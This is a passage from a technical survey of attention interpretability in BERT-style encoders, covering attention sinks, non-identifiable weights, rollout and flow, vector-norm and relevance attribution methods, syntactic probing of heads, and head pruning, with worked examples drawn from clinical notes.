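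In their explanation, a head can do almost nothing only if the sink's score is far above all the others. In a 128-token text where the other tokens have equal scores, the sink needs a lead of 9.4 to get a weight of 0.99 and 11.8 to get 0.999. Layer normalisation shrinks large numbers before they reach the head, so the previous layer's feed-forward network has to produce very large ones to create such a lead. Because softmax gives the other tokens some weight at any finite lead, training keeps pushing these numbers up.

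Experiments on generative models also suggest that attention sinks arise because weights must add up to 1. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token received an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so this high weight can depend little on the text's meaning. They then trained small models in which each head had an extra key with a value of zero, and the sink moved from the first token to that key. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token.

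In another version, Gu, Pang and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. It rose to 30% when they divided the sigmoid weights by their total so that the weights added up to 1 again. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this division reduced the share from 45% to 2.5% but made predictions slightly worse. They conclude that sinks come at least partly from the requirement that weights add up to 1.

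Attention sinks can form in models that don't read from left to right. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds them in LLaDA-8B, a generative model that fills in masked tokens and, like an encoder, attends in both directions.

### Whether a sink is idle

Two papers on generative models give sinks a more active role than holding a head's spare weight. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks stop a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each layer blends vectors, which could become hard to tell apart after many layers, and weight on a sink slows this down. This fits well with the no-op reading, but it makes the sink's weight an important part of the model's behaviour rather than a leftover that a reader can largely ignore. The paper also found that a model trained without a special start marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes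 first.

The other proposal, the "catch, tag, release" mechanism described in *Attention Sinks* (2025), is harder to reconcile with a no-op. In a two-layer model built for a mathematical proof, every token after a separator puts almost all its attention weight on that separator. The separator's value then adds the same large "tag" to all their vectors, and the second layer uses the tag to decide which tokens to average, so the sink passes on information that the model needs. Kobayashi and colleagues measured short vectors for [SEP] in BERT, so tagging is unlikely to be its main use there, although a short vector could still carry a small tag. Researchers therefore have to check a sink's value vector as well as its attention weight to tell whether the token is idle.

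### Removing sinks

Bondarenko and colleagues tested two ways of letting a head do nothing without a sink. One is clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. In one setting,

new weight = 1.03 × old weight − 0.03, or 0 if this is negative

so any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly 0. The other is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

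gated output = *g* × (weighted sum of values)

The head computes the gate *g* from the current token's vector. If *g* is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its weights are.

They trained BERT-base from scratch with each method. The largest number in the attention layers' output averaged 735 in the original model, 20 with clipping and 39 with gating. Both methods also slightly improved the prediction of hidden words. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty, was 4.41 with clipping and 4.45 with gating, compared with 4.49 for the original. After compression to 8 bits, the original's perplexity rose to 1,294, while the other two stayed below 5. Gating also worked in OPT, a generative model, but clipping made OPT's predictions worse, and they could not explain why. They show only example maps of the attention weights, so the experiment doesn't establish how much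 of [SEP]'s share remains in a gated encoder.

That measurement exists for generative models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates:

| Gate | Average weight on the first token | Largest number in the token vectors (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output, computed from the current token | 4.8% | 94 |
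| The same, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 |
| On each head's output, but the same for every text | 36.4% | 471 |
| On each head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could close. The gate on the values removed most of the extreme numbers but left a large sink. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require extreme numbers, so the close link between the two in BERT may not hold in every model.

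*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar result. Gates eliminated sinks when they used the current contextual vector, but not when they were fixed or used only the token's position or starting vector. The paper interprets a sink as a hidden gate that the model learns when it has no explicit one. On this interpretation, the weight on a sink shows how far a head is switched off for a particular token.

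*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) goes further and concludes that any change that lets a head use less than its full attention will remove the sink. Qiu and colleagues' results do not fully fit that conclusion, because the first token kept 30% of the weight with a shared gate, which also lets heads pass on less.

BERT-based medical encoders such as ClinicalBERT and PubMedBERT keep BERT's softmax and its [SEP] token, so sinks can form in them for the same reason. But Clark, Kobayashi, Bondarenko and their colleagues all studied general BERT, so the size of the effect in a medical encoder has to be measured separately.

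### Different weights, same output

Even with the values taken into account, a head's output may not reveal which weights produced it. Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values:

| Weights | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1 + 2 + 3)/3 | 2 |

Heat maps of these weights would highlight the two outer words, only the middle word, or all three equally. The rest of the network would receive the same number each time. (Softmax cannot produce a weight of exactly 0, but 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 also give 2.)

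Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this can happen in any head when the text is long enough. In BERT-base, a head's output for one token is 64 numbers, each a weighted sum, so a given output sets 64 equations for the weights. The requirement that the weights add up to 1 sets another. A text with more than 65 tokens has more weights than equations, so some list of changes to the weights leaves both the output and the total unchanged. In the example above, the list is (1, −2, 1). The changes add up to 0, and so do their effects on the output (1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3). Adding one-sixth of this list to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and subtracting one-third of it gives (0, 1, 0).

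The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax makes every original weight greater than 0, so adding a small enough multiple of the changes keeps them all positive. Every smaller multiple works too, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. For a 500-token note, the changes can go in at least 500 − 65 = 435 independent directions.

The proof does not show how different the alternatives look. A weight that is already close to 0 can be lowered only slightly before it becomes negative, so a head that gives [SEP] a weight of 0.99 might have infinitely many alternatives that all look much the same on a heat map. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also objects that the proof starts from the finished weights and leaves out how the head computes them from queries and keys. The paper includes this step and finds that the size of the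 keys strongly affects whether the weights are unique. Some mathematically valid alternatives may be impossible for the head's queries and keys to produce.

### Attempts to find a unique set of weights

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the rest effective attention. In Wikipedia passages, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from it as texts got longer. The peak in attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared, as did the sharp peak in attention to punctuation in the last layers. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that effective attention was less associated with [SEP] than ordinary attention when they tested BERT on several language tasks.

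This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' result for long passages, but not for short ones. In the three-token "lesions" example, effective attention could easily leave [SEP] at 0.80, even though its vector is tiny. Effective attention removes only the part of a weight that cancels out completely, whereas measuring vector length also detects contributions that are small but not zero.

Effective attention can be negative and need not add up to 1, so it is hard to read as a set of shares. For the values 1, 2 and 3, all three sets of weights have the effective attention (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The third token has the highest effective attention even for a head that gave it a weight of 0.

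In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to fix this. They argue that an explanation should support statements such as "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different", and that non-unique weights undermine such statements. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that affects neither their total nor the output. All sets of weights with the same output then share one efficient version, whose weights always add up to 1. In the example, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

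They also claim, incorrectly, to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a proper set of attention weights. With the values 1, 2 and 3, for example, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have the efficient version (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Both sets add up to 1 and give an output of 1.03, but the third weight in the efficient version is negative.

Naim and Asher tested models with a single layer of pooling attention on top of a recurrent or simpler network, not transformers. On four sets of reviews and news texts, replacing the weights with their efficient version left the predictions almost unchanged, as expected from the mathematics. In another test, they replaced each weight *a* with 1 − *a* before computing the efficient version, and the predictions changed. But in a 100-token text these new weights add up to 99, so unless they were rescaled, the change may come from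 the larger total rather than the different pattern.

Although different sets of weights can produce the same output, a trained head computes only one set for any given text, and a head with the weights (0, 1, 0) did take its information from the second token. The three sets of weights give the same output only while the values stay the same. If an edit to the text changed the third value from 3 to 6 but not the weights, the outputs would be 3.5, 2 and 3. A researcher can therefore tell the three heads apart by changing the third token.

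## What happens to attention across many layers

In the first layer of an encoder, a weight from "effusion" to "no" links two words, because each vector still stands for a single token. By layer 12, the previous 11 layers have mixed information from other tokens into both vectors. The vector at the position of "effusion" may contain the negation, so a large weight from [CLS] to "effusion" could bring in information from "no" even if the weight from [CLS] to "no" is close to 0. A heat map of layer 12 doesn't show this, because the software labels each position with the word that started there.

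Information from one input token can reach the final [CLS] vector by many routes, because it can be at any position at each of the 11 levels between the input and layer 12's output. A 500-token note has 500¹¹ such routes, or about 5 × 10²⁹. Residual connections carry information forward at the same position, and attention can move it to other positions. The feed-forward networks also change each vector before the next layer computes its attention weights.

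The token labels still carry some information, since Brunner and colleagues could predict the original token well from its vector inside BERT, especially in the shallower layers. But it is difficult to work out how much of each input token ends up in a later vector.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads in each layer. It then averages the resulting table *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, to represent the residual connection:

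*Â* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*

Finally, it multiplies the tables of all the layers, with the last layer on the left:

rollout = *Â*₁₂ … *Â*₂*Â*₁

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads "effusion resolved". In each pair of numbers below, the first is the share from "effusion" and the second is the share from "resolved":

| Row | Layer 1 weights | Averaged with identity | Layer 2 weights | Averaged with identity |
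|---|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| resolved | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

The final vector for "effusion" can receive information from the original "effusion" by two routes. One stays at the same position in both layers (0.7 × 0.6), and the other passes through the position of "resolved" (0.3 × 0.3):

share from "effusion" = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

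share from "resolved" = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

The last layer's weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so a heat map of that layer would make "resolved" look more important, while rollout gives the two words almost equal weight. Multiplying the tables without the identity matrix would give 0.44 and 0.56, so more than half of the difference between the last layer's weights and the rollout weights comes from the residual connection.

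A rollout score is the share of a final vector that would come from an input token if every layer only averaged vectors, in proportions set by the attention weights and the residual connection. Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the output projection, normalisation, the feed-forward networks and differences between heads. It also treats attention and the residual connection as contributing equally in every layer. Its scores are never negative, so it cannot show two contributions cancelling. Nor do the scores depend on the prediction. If an encoder uses one [CLS] vector to predict both pneumonia and heart failure, rollout gives the same map for both.

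Another problem is that repeated averaging makes the rows of the table more alike. In the example, the two rows differ by 0.3 in layer 1 and by 0.6 in layer 2, but only by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the rollout. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this effect in encoders that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements, with one token per measurement. Their coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows have nothing in common. It was 0.17 with three layers and 0.00076 with eleven, although the models predicted age about equally well. If a text encoder behaved the same way, the rollout for "pneumonia" would be almost identical to that for every other word in the note.

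Biccari and colleagues also ranked the measurements by rollout and by a gradient-based method that divides a prediction among its inputs. On average, the two methods' top six had three to five measurements in common, depending on the model's depth, but the correlation across all 72 measurements was close to zero.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same averaged weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. The score is the largest amount that could flow between a final vector and an input token. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example:

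flow from "effusion" = min(0.7, 0.6) + min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.9

flow from "resolved" = min(0.7, 0.4) + min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7

The scores don't add up to 1 because the method computes each maximum separately, and the maxima can use the same capacity. With more layers, several routes to one token share connections, so a program has to search for the best combination of routes.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer encoder that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model needs "key" and should disregard "cabinets". To estimate each token's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these estimates with the attention scores for [CLS] in 2,000 sentences, using rank correlation:

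| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods were much better than raw attention from the last layer. But raw attention from the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, did almost as well as either.

The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Correlations with gradient-based scores in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout also did poorly on medical records when researchers compared it with evidence that coders had marked.

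### Measuring the residual connection

One weakness of rollout is its assumption that the residual connection contributes exactly half. In their 2021 study, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the actual share by extending their vector-length method beyond the attention heads. They first write a token's vector, after attention and the residual connection, as a sum of parts, one from each token, and count the old vector in the token's own part. They then split the normalisation step among the parts:

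normalised part = (part − mean of part) / standard deviation of whole vector × *γ*

Apart from the constant *β*, the normalised parts add up exactly to the layer's normalised vector. Comparing the length of the combined parts from other tokens with the length of the token's own part shows how much context the step adds.

The measured share of other tokens in BERT-base is 19%, compared with estimates of 97% from attention weights alone, 22% from vector length without normalisation and 49% under rollout's assumption. The difference between rollout's figure and the measured one compounds over many layers. As a rough guide, if these averages held in all 12 layers, the path that stays at a token's own position throughout would carry 0.03% of the final vector under rollout's assumption (0.514¹²) and 8% with the measured share (0.812¹²). Rollout therefore spreads each token's information much too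 widely.

The share also varies by token, so no fixed number would be right for every token. In the middle and later layers, it was 15–20% overall and 19–30% for masked tokens, which the model has to predict from context.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extend these measurements to the second residual connection and normalisation in each layer. GlobEnc makes a table of vector lengths for each layer and then multiplies the tables as rollout does. They tested it on BERT-base models fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores for [CLS] and a gradient-based score that multiplies the gradient by the token's starting vector:

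| Information in each layer's table | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
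| The same, plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement over rollout came from the vector lengths and the measured residual. Combining the layers also mattered. For sentiment, the last layer's table alone scored only 0.41. Adding just the first normalisation made the scores much worse. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few unusually large scaling factors in one normalisation tend to oppose those in the other, and suspect that the two partly cancel out. Including more of a layer's computation can therefore give worse results if the second normalisation is left out.

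The test shows that GlobEnc agrees with one gradient-based score, but not that it is faithful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, point out that adding a constant to the inputs can make gradient scores misleading without changing the prediction. Such methods also often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

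### Following vectors through the layers

Like the original vector-length measure, GlobEnc does not account for direction. Suppose a layer's output is the single number 4, the sum of 5 from "effusion" and −1 from "no". By length, "effusion" contributes 83% and "no" 17%, even though "no" lowers the output.

ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead scores each part by how close it is to the whole output:

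score = ‖output‖ − ‖output − part‖, or 0 if this is negative

In the example, "effusion" scores 4 − 1 = 3 and "no" scores 0, because 4 − 5 is negative. ALTI converts the scores to shares, here 100% and 0%, and multiplies the layers' tables as in rollout. Its scores are better at identifying the tokens that a vector resembles, but they can miss a token that mainly opposes the others, which could be the effect a doctor wants to see when the token is a negation.

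*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the representation at every position into one vector per input token. It carries these vectors through the encoder and reduces them to single numbers only at the end. The feed-forward network is the difficult step because applying its GELU function to each part separately would give the wrong total. DecompX therefore applies GELU to the total and multiplies each part by the ratio of GELU's output to its input. For example, if an input of 1 consists of 3 from one token and −2 from another, GELU turns the 1 into 0.84, and the parts become 2.52 and −1.68.

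At the end, the classifier converts each token's part into a positive or negative contribution to the model's score for a class. DecompX consistently beat earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard tests of faithfulness on several datasets. However, the ratio it uses to divide GELU's output is a choice, since other ways of dividing it would also make the parts add up correctly.

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), directly measures how much one token affects another within a layer. It sets the first token's value vectors to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged and reruns the layer. The score is the distance between the second token's old and new output vectors. The rerun includes the feed-forward network without approximation, and the paper reports better results than other methods on linguistic and faithfulness tests. But the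 score covers only one layer at a time, and a large change in a vector may not change the prediction.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from a prediction. It starts with the model's score for one class and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. When a number *z* is a sum of parts, the basic rule is

relevance of part = (part / *z*) × relevance of *z*

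If *z* is 2, the sum of 3 and −1, and has a relevance of 4, the two parts get relevances of 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the relevances in every layer should add up to the prediction's score.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), by Chefer and colleagues, handles the problem by combining relevance with gradients. For every attention weight, the method computes a relevance and the gradient of the class score. It multiplies the two, replaces negative results with 0 and averages over the heads:

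table for one layer = *I* + average over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)

The method then multiplies the layers' tables as in rollout. Unlike rollout, it can give different maps for pneumonia and heart failure. Because it removes negative results, it shows evidence for a class but not against it.

Some early versions of relevance propagation for transformers covered the attention blocks but skipped the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers both. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses an efficient version of AttnLRP that multiplies each input by a modified gradient. The modifications apply at attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, so that the results approximate relevance scores.

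The individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. For example, 6 and −2 add up to 4, as do 1 and 3. Researchers still disagree about the rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which relevance differs from the effect of removing a token, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to account for position.

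The methods also differ greatly in cost. These estimates are for a 12-layer encoder with 768-number vectors and a 500-token note:

| Method | Meaning of a score | Cost beyond running the encoder once |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Share of a vector, if layers only averaged | About 3 million multiplications for [CLS] |
| Flow | Largest amount the weights could carry | Up to about 9 trillion steps |
| GlobEnc | Combined share of vector lengths | A length for each pair of tokens in every layer |
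| ALTI | Combined closeness to each layer's output | A distance for each pair of tokens in every layer |
| DecompX | Signed contribution to a class score | 192 million numbers to carry through each layer |
| Value Zeroing | Change in a vector when one value is zero | 6,000 reruns of a single layer |
| Relevance propagation | Share of a class score | At least one backward pass for each class |

Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because it is so slow. GlobEnc is more practical. On 256 short reviews, Modarressi and colleagues computed it and all the simpler versions in about five seconds, while a layer-by-layer gradient method took two hours. Relevance propagation takes little compute for a single prediction, but explaining every output of a model that assigns 50 diagnosis codes takes 50 backward passes.

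### One layer compared with four

Because ordinary text has no record of which words a prediction should depend on, Wang and colleagues simulated data with known dependencies. In their basic setting, ten variables change over time, and each depends on about three earlier values from the last five time steps. A transformer takes all 50 values from those steps as tokens and learns to predict the next value of every variable. The researchers then select the highest-scoring tokens for each variable and compare them with the true dependencies.

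Attention weights recovered the dependencies much more accurately in transformers trained with one layer than in those trained with four, where the weights showed little about the dependencies. The one-layer weights also agreed better with AttnLRP's relevance scores.

The deep models had learned the dependencies. With relevance scores, the method reached an F1 of 0.95 in the basic setting and between 0.40 and 0.73 on several kinds of nonlinear data. Deeper models also did better than shallow ones with these scores on nonlinear data and long time lags. Wang and colleagues then changed each input by one standard deviation and measured the effect on the predictions. The effects correlated strongly with the relevance scores, so the scores reflected what the model used as well as how the data had been generated.

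Wang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that, in deeper models, raw attention can fail to reflect which inputs a prediction depends on. Abnar and Zuidema similarly found that raw attention was informative in the first layer of a six-layer encoder and much less so in later layers. But Wang and colleagues used small decoders with 64-number vectors and simulated measurements. Their experiment doesn't show how quickly attention becomes uninformative in a 12-layer clinical encoder, where large residual connections may help each position keep more information about its original word.

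## What attention heads pick out in general language

In 2019, several research groups compared BERT's attention weights with sentences in which linguists or parsing software had marked the grammar. They wanted to know whether individual heads track grammatical relations, which is a separate question from whether the weights explain a prediction. Clark and colleagues said they would count a head that had learned a relation as an important finding even if the model did not always use it for a task.

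### Testing a head for one relation

In "the scan showed a small effusion", "effusion" is the object of "showed". To test whether a head links objects to their verbs, a researcher takes the head's row of weights for "effusion", finds the other word with the largest weight and checks whether it is "showed". The head's accuracy is the share of objects in a corpus for which that word is the object's verb.

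Clark and colleagues ran the test on all 144 heads of BERT-base, using text from the *Wall Street Journal*. They ignored [SEP] and [CLS]. When the tokenizer split a word, they added up the weights going to its pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so the weights from each word still added up to 1. They tested every relation in both directions, such as from object to verb and from verb to object.

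A head can score well without tracking grammar at all. "The" usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always gives most of its weight to the next word would often be right about determiners. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-distance rule, such as "the partner is the next word":

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
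| Object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The results for objects and determiners are impressive because BERT's training included no grammatical labels. For a noun that modifies another noun, as in "chest pain", the best head did no better than the rule, so its score of 70% is not evidence that it tracks grammar.

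The test uses only the order of the weights, not their size. A head counts as correct if it gives [SEP] 0.90, the verb 0.04 and every other word less than 0.04.

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same person or thing, such as "the patient" and "she". The best head gave the most weight to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A simple rule-based program designed for the task reached 69%.

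### The risk in choosing the best of 144 heads

Each best head's score is the highest of 144, so it is partly luck. Suppose that no head tracks a relation and each has a 50% chance of being right on any example. On 100 examples, the heads' scores would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the heads were independent, the best of them would score about 63% by luck alone. On 10,000 examples, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points and the best head would score only about 51%. Luck can therefore raise the best score most for rare relations, which have fewer examples.

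In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on a copy with random parameters. The best head for objects scored 86.4% in the trained model and 12.9% in the random one, compared with 40.5% for the best fixed-distance rule. For subjects, the figures were 60.7%, 16.8% and 40.4%. These differences are too large to be explained by luck in choosing a head.

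The random model scored highest, at 22.2%, on clauses that act as subjects, as in "what the scan showed was unclear". All the percentages that Htut and colleagues report for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that their corpus had only 27 examples of it. The best head's score rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after fine-tuning on inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They suggest that such training encourages long-distance links, but with 27 examples, the rise amounts to only four more correct. Scores for adverbial clauses also rose, from 26.6% to 34.5%, so there may be a real effect, but its size is very uncertain.

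Even Clark and colleagues' full table is partly selected. It contains the ten most common relations and five others that they included because heads did well on them. They acknowledge that heads only slightly beat the simple rule on many relations. A reader who saw only the best examples would overestimate how much grammar the heads track.

The usual remedy is to choose the head on one set of sentences and report its accuracy on another. Researchers can also set a standard in advance for what counts as tracking a relation. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a 2022 survey, describes one such statistical framework from *The heads hypothesis* (2021), with thresholds that make the standard stricter or looser. The results suggest that heads in BERT's middle layers often have several roles, and that heads tracking grammar also tend to favour nearby words.

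### Recurring patterns

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked at the overall shape of each head's table of weights. They found five patterns:

- **Vertical:** most tokens give their weight to [CLS] or [SEP].
- **Diagonal:** tokens give their weight to the previous or next token.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of these two.
- **Block:** in a pair of sentences, tokens give their weight to their own sentence.
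- **Heterogeneous:** the weights vary with the text and have no fixed shape.

They labelled about 400 tables by hand, trained an image classifier on them and applied it to BERT-base models fine-tuned for several tasks. The share of tables classed as heterogeneous, the type they thought most likely to contain grammatical or semantic links, ranged from 32% for detecting paraphrases to 61% for detecting duplicate questions. They treat these figures as upper limits, because weights can vary with the text without matching any relation. Diagonal heads complicate the estimate, because the heads that seemed to link verbs to subjects all had diagonal patterns. English often puts a subject right next to its verb, so they could not tell from the weights whether such a head tracks grammar or position.

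The patterns also describe attention weights rather than the information that heads collect. When *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measured how much each input token contributes to a head's output, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, and the heads that had shown them looked much like heterogeneous ones. The block pattern remained only in the first four layers.

Kovaleva and colleagues then looked for links in meaning between words that are not next to each other. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" is linked to "he", the person who feels the emotion. For each head, they averaged the largest weight it gave to a linked pair across 473 short sentences. The two highest averages were 0.20 and 0.21. Both were above the 99th percentile for all heads, but the two highest of any 144 scores would rank that high. The researchers call this limited evidence.

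The result on negation is more relevant to clinical notes. After the model was fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question, some heads gave more weight than before to words such as "not" and "never". These weights were still negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP].

### From single relations to whole sentences

In a full grammatical analysis, every word except one depends on another word, and the links form a tree. Htut and colleagues tested whether a single head contains such a tree. For each head, a program selected the tree of links with the highest total weight. The best trees were far more accurate than those from the random model but only slightly better than the rule of linking each word to its neighbour. The heads also had an advantage because the program started from the correct root word. Clark and colleagues' results were similar. For all relations together,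 the best head scored 34.5% and the rule 26.3%.

All the heads together hold much more information about grammar than any single head. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to use the weights from all 144 heads to predict which word each word depends on. It was right 61% of the time with the weights alone and 77% when it also received a fixed GloVe vector for each word. A similar classifier with word vectors and distances but no attention reached 58%, and one with word vectors and attention from an untrained BERT reached only 30%. Information about grammar therefore seems to be spread over many heads. However, the classifier learned how to combine the weights from annotated sentences, so its accuracy shows that the weights contain this information but not that BERT uses it in the same way.

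*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) also found the link between verb and object especially informative. It compared four sentence constructions in fiction, and attention distinguished them best at that link. But after the second layer, a simple classifier could identify the construction from the vector of any of the sentence's main words, so the weights revealed less than the vectors did.

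### Removing heads

A match between a head's attention weights and grammar is a correlation. To find out whether the model depends on that head, researchers have to change the head and measure the effect.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero, without retraining. In an English-to-French translation model, this made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for four of those, the translations improved. With 96 tests at the 1% level, about one would be significant by chance. They then removed many heads together, starting with those whose output had the least effect on the model's error. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% in a BERT model fine-tuned for natural language inference, before performance noticeably fell, and it dropped sharply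 when they removed more.

In another experiment, they removed all but the best head in one layer. They first chose that head using the test data, then repeated the experiment with a head chosen on separate data. In the repeat, the translation encoder's average loss rose from 0.31 to 0.71 BLEU, although some of the increase may come from the change of test text. In BERT, the largest loss was 0.96 percentage points in both versions, and none of the losses was significant.

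Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close completely, and added a penalty for open gates:

total loss = translation loss + *λ* × expected number of open gates

A larger *λ* closes more gates. The researchers started from a trained English-to-Russian model and continued to train its encoder while the gates closed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. In a model trained on film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

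The last heads to be removed mostly had a recognisable role, giving most weight to a neighbouring token, a grammatical partner or the rarest word in the sentence. To count as grammatical, a head had to beat the fixed-distance rule by at least 10%. The training text affected these roles. The best head for finding a verb's subject scored 77% in the subtitle model but only 45% in the other model, whose training text rarely had first- or second-person subjects. Results from one kind of text may not hold for another.

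*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) seems to contradict this. It found almost no correlation (0.015) between a BERT head's tendency to survive pruning and whether the head had a heterogeneous pattern. But many of the surviving heads had diagonal patterns, which Voita and colleagues would count as a recognisable role. Both studies suggest that heads which pass on information from neighbouring words are important. They disagree mainly about heads with more complex patterns.

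Some heads may be redundant because a model has more heads than features to track. In the mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), performance holds up as long as about one head remains for each hidden feature in the data.

### Replacing weights with constants

Setting a head's output to zero removes its values as well as its weights, so it does not isolate the pattern of attention. Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled heads by giving every token in the text the same weight. On each task they tried, disabling the best choice of head improved the result by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Each gain is again the best of 144 results, so selection may explain some of it. But on two tasks, disabling a random head also helped on average, which selection cannot explain. Disabling either of the two heads that seemed to track links of meaning did not reduce accuracy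 on any task.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many texts. A head that gives the previous token 0.7 on average then gives it 0.7 in every text. The encoder still mixes information between tokens, but the proportions depend only on position, not on the words.

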